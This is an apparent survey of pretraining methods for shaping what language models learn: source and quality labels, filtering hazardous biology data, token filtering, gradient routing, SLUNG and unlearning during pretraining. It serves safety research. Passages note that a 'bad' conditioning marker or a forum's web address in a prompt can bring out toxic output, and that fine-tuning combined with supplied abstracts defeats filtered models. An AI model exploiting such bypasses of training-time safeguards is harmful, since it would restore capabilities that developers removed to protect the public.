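Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested the simplest kind of label. They trained models on made-up biographies and calculated how many bits of knowledge each model stored per parameter. In one experiment, an eighth of the text was useful, with each fact appearing 100 times. The rest was junk biographies drawn from 100 million other people.

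The junk reduced the models' capacity for useful knowledge to as little as a twentieth of its junk-free level. Putting the same special token in front of every useful biography restored it to half that level, although nobody had told the models that the token marked useful text. When each fact appeared 300 times instead of 100, models trained on the labelled data did as well as models trained on clean data with 100 appearances per fact. Putting a token in front of the junk instead also worked, but real junk comes from so many websites that a developer would struggle to label it all.

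Each person in the junk appeared so rarely that Allen-Zhu and Li consider what the models learned from it negligible. The label therefore protected the useful facts from interference, but the experiment can't show whether it would stop a model from learning a false claim that appears often. When the junk repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people, it didn't harm the useful knowledge even without a label, though the models presumably learned those biographies very well.

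*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to real web pages. Its method, MeCo, puts the website's name at the start of each document for the first 90% of training. The loss counts only the document's own tokens, so the model doesn't learn to predict the name. The last 10% of training uses plain documents, because users won't supply a web address with every question. Without this phase, the average score on ten tests fell by more than five points.

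A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% after training on 160 billion tokens with MeCo, against 55.7% with ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The researchers ran each experiment only once, but they found gains with four model sizes and three collections of web text.

Replacing each address with a random string worked equally well, so the benefit comes from grouping documents by source, not from any meaning in the address itself. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, as in implicit meta-learning, or may organise the material better without regard to quality. Topic labels did almost as well as the addresses, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

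MeCo leaves the less reputable sources' influence in the model, and a user can bring it out by putting a source's web address in the prompt. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no address in the prompt. It scored 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of a trivia website. The parameters were the same each time, so the address changed only which learned patterns the model used.

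### When labels don't help

Later studies found the benefit less dependable. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Full web addresses raised the average score from 46.7% to 47.8% when the prompt included five worked examples, but only to 46.9% when it included none. Quality labels did not help, and adding them to the addresses cancelled the gain. The researchers also couldn't reproduce MeCo's improvement, possibly because their data, model and tests differed.

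The quality labels may have been too crude. The worst documents had already been removed from the dataset, which left only three levels of quality. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used the same scores with an extra decimal place. The model then needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, about the same saving as with web addresses. Giving the model both kinds of label sped up learning at first, but the advantage faded. The improvement from finer scores is discouraging for a developer who wants to mark sources as "trusted" or "untrusted", since two levels are even coarser than three. However, the scores measured educational value, and a label for accuracy might behave differently.

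Labels can also do harm. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated text from 32 artificial grammars. They described each grammar with up to five labels and attached these to half of the training examples. They then gave the models the start of a sequence without labels and measured how often the models completed it grammatically.

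| Length of prompt | Trained without labels | With three labels | With five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 tokens | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 tokens | 82% | 88% | 83% |

A model trained with labels can rely on them to identify the grammar, so it gets less practice at recognising the grammar from a few words. It catches up with a model trained without labels once the prompt is long enough. Labels are therefore most likely to hurt when the prompt is a short question that doesn't mention a source, as is common with chatbots. The final phase of MeCo may reduce the problem, since it trains the model without labels.

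### Marking text as good or bad

Conditional training is an earlier method that labels the text's quality instead of its source. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) had a classifier rate every sentence in the training data for toxicity. They put a "good" marker before sentences that passed a threshold and a "bad" marker before the others, then trained a 124-million-parameter model on all the marked text. When they started the model with the "good" marker, its output had an average toxicity of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training.

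The study also compared this with an explicit weight on the loss. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's loss by

e^(R/β)

where R is minus the sentence's toxicity and β is a constant. If β is 0.1, a harmless sentence has a weight of 1 and a sentence with a toxicity of 0.5 has a weight of about 0.007. Conditional training produced less toxic text than this method and stayed closer to the output of GPT-3, which the researchers used as a measure of general ability. It also beat data filtering on both counts, though filtering did better at making models follow a style guide for computer code. The weights depended on each sentence's toxicity, so this is only indirect evidence about weights for trusted and distrusted sources.

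Conditional training is useful because the model still learns from the bad text, and Korbak and colleagues wanted it to gain general ability from toxic sentences without imitating them. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes how the developers set the probability of generating the markers to zero to keep them out of the output. That setting applies only during generation and doesn't change the model's parameters. Someone with a copy of the model could begin a prompt with the "bad" marker and would probably get the kind of text that followed it in training.

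*Safety Pretraining* (2025) scatters a single marker through unsafe passages, where it makes up 5% of the tokens. When the model later writes an answer, the software steers away from continuations that make the marker likely to follow. This works only if the model can still recognise unsafe material, so the developer has to leave some knowledge of it in the parameters.

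## Can training confine or exclude what may later have to go?

A developer who does not want a model to learn certain material can leave it out of the training data, which is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. This suits material the developer expects to cause trouble, such as instructions for making weapons, but it comes too late for someone who complains after training. The developer can also train on the material while confining its effect to a few parameters, then delete those parameters later.

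Pretraining is the natural time to confine or exclude material that may later have to be removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that models seem to acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage.

### Leaving documents out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted models that lacked the hazardous biology in WMDP but were otherwise normal. Their filter has two stages:

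1. A language model draws up a list of telling terms, such as "pathogen", from about 24,000 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data, which lets through more than 91% of them.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, checks the rest and rejects those it rates as hazardous.

The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every document the list catches, or 8.4% of the main training data. Another version used both stages on the last 50 billion tokens, which cut the share of documents discarded there from 9.4% to 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

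Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so before testing the models, the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, while their general abilities showed no loss.

The researchers then trained the models on hazardous biology papers to see how much training it would take for them to learn the material. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Those safeguards used circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, much as RMU does. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

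A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone else supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models then answered well. Models with circuit breaking often failed even with the answer in front of them, so the two methods complement each other. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract. (For a company that keeps its model on its own servers, this weakness has a use, since the company can open a restricted database to trusted customers only.)

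The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on deliberately false biology papers, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment with a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The company describes this as a 33% reduction, because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above guessing and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. Since even the unfiltered model did little better than guessing, the experiment is weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance* on whether filtering can keep hazardous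 knowledge out of a capable model. Tests of harmless abilities showed no significant drop. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

Their choice of classifier shows how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. They tested classifiers on documents written by a language model, and the best was a large model with written instructions about what counts as harmful. But when they added it to the filter as a second check, the trained model's hazardous score rose slightly. They suggest that real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

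### Leaving words out

Removing whole documents is a coarse way to filter training data. GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in the English documents it was trained on. Rathi and Radford (2026) give this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and filter single tokens instead. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving their knowledge of biology.

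They tested two versions, loss masking and removal. Loss masking gives each medical token a loss of zero but leaves it in the text, so the model reads it without learning to predict it. Removal also sets the loss to zero, but replaces the token with a blank marker.

The comparison measured how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as each version did. For the largest model with token removal, this was about a seven-thousandth of the computation used to train it. For document filtering, it was about a thirtieth. Token filtering also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

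The ranking was similar when Rathi and Radford trained the models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered model. Document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times and removal 13 times. The gap between loss masking and removal suggests that a model learns something about a word merely by using it to predict the words around it.

Token filters depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can set it to remove far too much text and compensate with a larger model, but this reduces the model's ability somewhat on every subject.

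A model that lacks medical knowledge can still learn to recognise which questions to refuse. After training to refuse medical questions, the models with token removal refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing more harmless questions. But the model with document filtering generalised poorly and refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

### Giving unwanted text its own parameters

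Gradient masking keeps unwanted text in the training data but sets the learning rate to zero for most parameters while the model trains on that text. If the developer reserves some parameters for it, the update on a labelled example is

reserved parameters ← reserved parameters − η · gradient

other parameters ← other parameters − 0 · gradient

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the general method. For language models, the method adds neurons to some layers, directs the learning from chosen tokens into them, and deletes them after training, followed by a short repair run on harmless text. It also allows a negative learning rate for the other neurons, so that they unlearn what the added ones learn.

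Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM, in work with researchers at Anthropic. To remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, they proceeded as follows:

1. Reserve a small part of every layer: one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 neurons.
2. On articles labelled as biology, run the whole model and compute all the gradients, then set the gradients of the unreserved parameters to zero.
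3. On articles labelled as safe, switch the reserved parameters off, so that the others learn to work without them.
4. On unlabelled articles, train all the parameters as usual.
5. When training ends, set the reserved parameters to zero.

The earlier method by Cloud and colleagues blocks gradients during backpropagation, which also disturbs the gradients of the parameters that should be updated. SGTM computes every gradient, then discards the unwanted ones.

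### Why unlabelled text follows

If the labels were perfect, the developer could filter out the labelled text. Gradient masking is attractive because it also confines much of what the model learns from text that the labels missed, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

Suppose a model's guess is u + r, where u is an ordinary parameter and r a reserved one, and a set of documents teaches the answer 10. Labelled documents move only r. If they bring it to 8, the unlabelled documents correct the remaining error of 2. Their gradient is u + r − 10 for both parameters, so each rises by 1, and training ends with u = 1 and r = 9. Setting r to zero then leaves a guess of 1. If the developer had instead filtered out the labelled documents and trained on the rest, the model would have learned the full 10.

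Absorption is weaker if training alternates between labelled and unlabelled documents from the start. With equal numbers of each, r moves about twice as far as u, and deleting r leaves a guess of about 3.3.

In a real network, another effect also helps sort the text this way. Once the reserved neurons respond to biology, they are more active on an unlabelled biology article than on one about football, so the biology article changes them more. Shilov and colleagues tested this with a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with some parameters reserved for Spanish. Without masking, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved parameters than English text did. The difference was slight in the other parameters. The researchers don't think gradient size fully explains the sorting.

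Absorption can extend beyond the material the developer labels. Cloud and colleagues directed only the word "California" into one position in a model's activations, but after training, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also aligned with that position. An older design, in which unlabelled text never activates the reserved module, showed no absorption. This is expected if a module must take part in a prediction to reduce that prediction's error.

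### When labels are missing

Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and used gradient routing to try to remove what it learned from stories that mention forests or trees, a fifth of the data. When some of these stories had no label, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after brief retraining on 64 forest stories. When all of them were labelled, filtering was the most robust. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

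A test with a 700-million-parameter model had a similar drawback. The researchers routed just 20 words related to virology, including "virus" and "vaccine". At first, deleting the reserved neurons hurt the model's performance on general text even more than on virology. After a short repair and a little retraining on virology, the loss was 0.18 higher than before on virology papers and 0.03 higher on general text. Leaving the 20 words out of the measurement barely changed the virology figure, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those words.

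SGTM reduced these drawbacks. In the bilingual experiment, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model, whereas filtering would have let all of it through. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but models this small are a weak basis for predictions about large ones.

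The Wikipedia experiment trained a 254-million-parameter model on articles labelled by Wikipedia's own topic classifier, with its ordinary mistakes left in. At any given level of general ability, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either a filter that discarded biology articles or a stricter one that also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM needed 5–6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

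Shilov and colleagues then trained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. This took 50 steps for RMU, 325 for the ordinary filter, and 350 for both SGTM and the strict filter. Relearning therefore took seven times as long with SGTM as with RMU, but hardly longer than when the articles were left out. Part of SGTM's small lead over the ordinary filter may arise because the SGTM model was slightly weaker and so learned more slowly. The lead disappeared in the later stages of relearning when SGTM was compared with a filtered model of the same general ability, whose training the researchers had stopped early.

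SGTM doesn't achieve exact unlearning. The reserved parameters take part in predictions on unlabelled text, so what they learned from the labelled text affects the gradients of all the other parameters. A model retrained without the labelled text would have different gradients, and setting the reserved parameters to zero after training can't undo the difference.

### Several removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. The model has a shared core and a small module for each of virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. One training run gives all 16 combinations of the four modules, while filtering needs a new run for each combination.

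The researchers scored each model by the fraction of the ordinary training run needed to predict a subject equally well, so a model that has lost nothing scores 1. With complete labels, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering. With labels on only half the data, the average score on the switched-off subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

This design is further from exact unlearning than SGTM. In the main experiment, a batch of virology text updated the virology module every time and the shared core half the time. This is close to giving the text a source weight of one half in the core, and switching off the module doesn't remove the text's influence there. Roland and colleagues allow this influence because a module works better when the core is also trained on some of the module's subject.

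The method's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and for both methods the gap between removed and retained subjects widened as the models got larger. The researchers trained each of the largest models only once. Their relearning test used about half a million tokens, and they expect that more training would restore part of the knowledge even in a filtered model.

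Gradient routing may also be unnecessary when the labels are complete. Roland and colleagues trained a core on general text, froze it, then trained a separate adapter for each subject. This matched their own method on most measures, although the adapters interfered with one another when several were active. The approach resembles the modular models with an opt-out, in which a data owner's text never enters the shared parameters.

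### Reading risky text without learning to write it

Some developers want a model to understand harmful text, for instance to moderate a forum. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, propose a method called SLUNG for this purpose. It labels each token as safe or risky and minimises

−Σ ln p over the safe tokens − Σ f over the risky tokens

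where p is the probability of the token. Masked SLUNG sets f to zero, so it works like the loss masking of Rathi and Radford. The model still has to make sense of a risky word to predict the safe words that follow.

The other version, unlikelihood SLUNG, sets f to ln(1 − p), which makes risky tokens less likely. The gradient with respect to a token's own score is p, so unlike in gradient ascent, it shrinks as the model forgets.

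In one experiment, Wang and colleagues took a one-billion-parameter model near the end of its pretraining and added 212 million tokens of Reddit discussions that its developers' filter had rejected as toxic. Models trained with either version of SLUNG recognised toxic comments better, and wrote less toxic text, than a model trained on the same data in the ordinary way. The model trained with the unlikelihood version also became slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts, probably because it had learned to avoid Reddit's style as well as the insults.

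They also trained models on TOFU's invented authors and labelled only the authors' names as risky.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model often gave a name by copying it from the question. When asked what Roshni Rahman is known for, the SLUNG models began their answers with "She" and correctly named her genre.

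This is suppression by design, since the model keeps what it learned about each author. It might help a developer avoid reproducing a copyrighted passage, but it would do little for a patient who wants her diagnosis forgotten. Wang and colleagues didn't train a model from scratch this way or test whether specially written prompts could get the model to output the names.

### Unlearning while the model is still learning

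Masked SLUNG gives risky text a weight of zero. A developer can go below zero and apply an unlearning loss throughout pretraining, so that the model never gets far with the unwanted subject. There are several objections to this:

- Mistakes in the labels become more harmful. A filter that wrongly flags a useful article only wastes it, but gradient ascent trains the model against it.
- A dangerous ability may come from a combination of harmless texts that no classifier would flag.
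- Developers learn how well their labels worked only after an expensive training run, whereas they can repeat a short unlearning run on a finished model until they like the result.
- Gradient ascent tends to ruin finished models, so it might ruin unfinished ones too.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested the idea with medicine as the unwanted subject. They filtered out the most medical documents, which held a fifth of all tokens, and used the most medical quarter of these for gradient ascent. After every 50 ordinary steps, the model took one gradient-ascent step at three to five times the current learning rate. They counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

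| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the larger size, relearning took about 20 times as long with gradient ascent as with filtering alone, and the model predicted general text almost as well as an unfiltered one. Ordinary training seems to repair the damage from gradient ascent as it occurs. At the smaller size, gradient ascent also did better than six more careful losses that Glarou and Jaggi tried.

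Glarou and Jaggi keep separate sets of the Adam optimiser's running averages for ordinary training and gradient ascent, because when the two share averages, each distorts the other's steps. With shared averages, the models became far worse at biology. They also knew less about medicine, but most of that difference disappeared within a few steps of relearning.

Their results answer the objection about collapse, at least for small models, but not the other objections. They didn't vary the quality of the classifier. They also suspect that a larger model might have enough capacity to both learn medicine from unfiltered text and suppress it, which would make the filter more important.

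Even the best figure in the table, two million tokens, is only 0.01% of what the largest model read in pretraining, and every model in the study caught up. Filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted training on 300 million tokens, but that study used a different measure and models nearly seven times as large. It tested models with questions that required particular facts, whereas a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary.

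*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports a test in which models never trained on a skill needed roughly 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had unlearned it. The never-trained models still needed only 2–3% of the tokens in the original training run. Excluding a skill from training makes it slower to learn later than unlearning does, but a model that is good at everything else can still learn it quickly.

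### What the developer has to know in advance

| Method | Needed before training | Possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Document or token filtering | Labels for nearly all the unwanted text | Adding the text back through further training |
| Gradient masking | Labels for some of the unwanted text and, for SGTM, some safe text, plus reserved parameters | Deleting the reserved parameters, or keeping a second version with them |
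| SLUNG | A label for every risky token | Nothing to delete, since the knowledge is spread through the model |
| Gradient ascent in pretraining | Labels for the filter and a set of clear examples | Adding the text back, probably more slowly |

Most of these labels describe a subject or a language. A classifier can detect that a page is about vaccines far more easily than it can detect whether the page is accurate. Absorption might make this worse, because it gathers similar text. If a developer reserved parameters for false claims about vaccines, those parameters would probably also store information from accurate articles, and deleting them would remove some of both. None of these experiments tried to separate true from false text on one subject.

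Suppose a model has parameters reserved for biology, and a man asks the developer to remove a newspaper story about his divorce. The story had no label and didn't resemble biology, so training on it changed mainly the ordinary parameters. Deleting the reserved parameters would remove the model's knowledge of biology but not the story. The developer would still have to retrain the model or use an unlearning method that works on finished models.

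Excluding too much is easier to correct. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so a developer can restore the missing subject with a reasonable amount of further training. The restored knowledge may be slightly worse, since Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes learn a subject less well after pretraining than during it.
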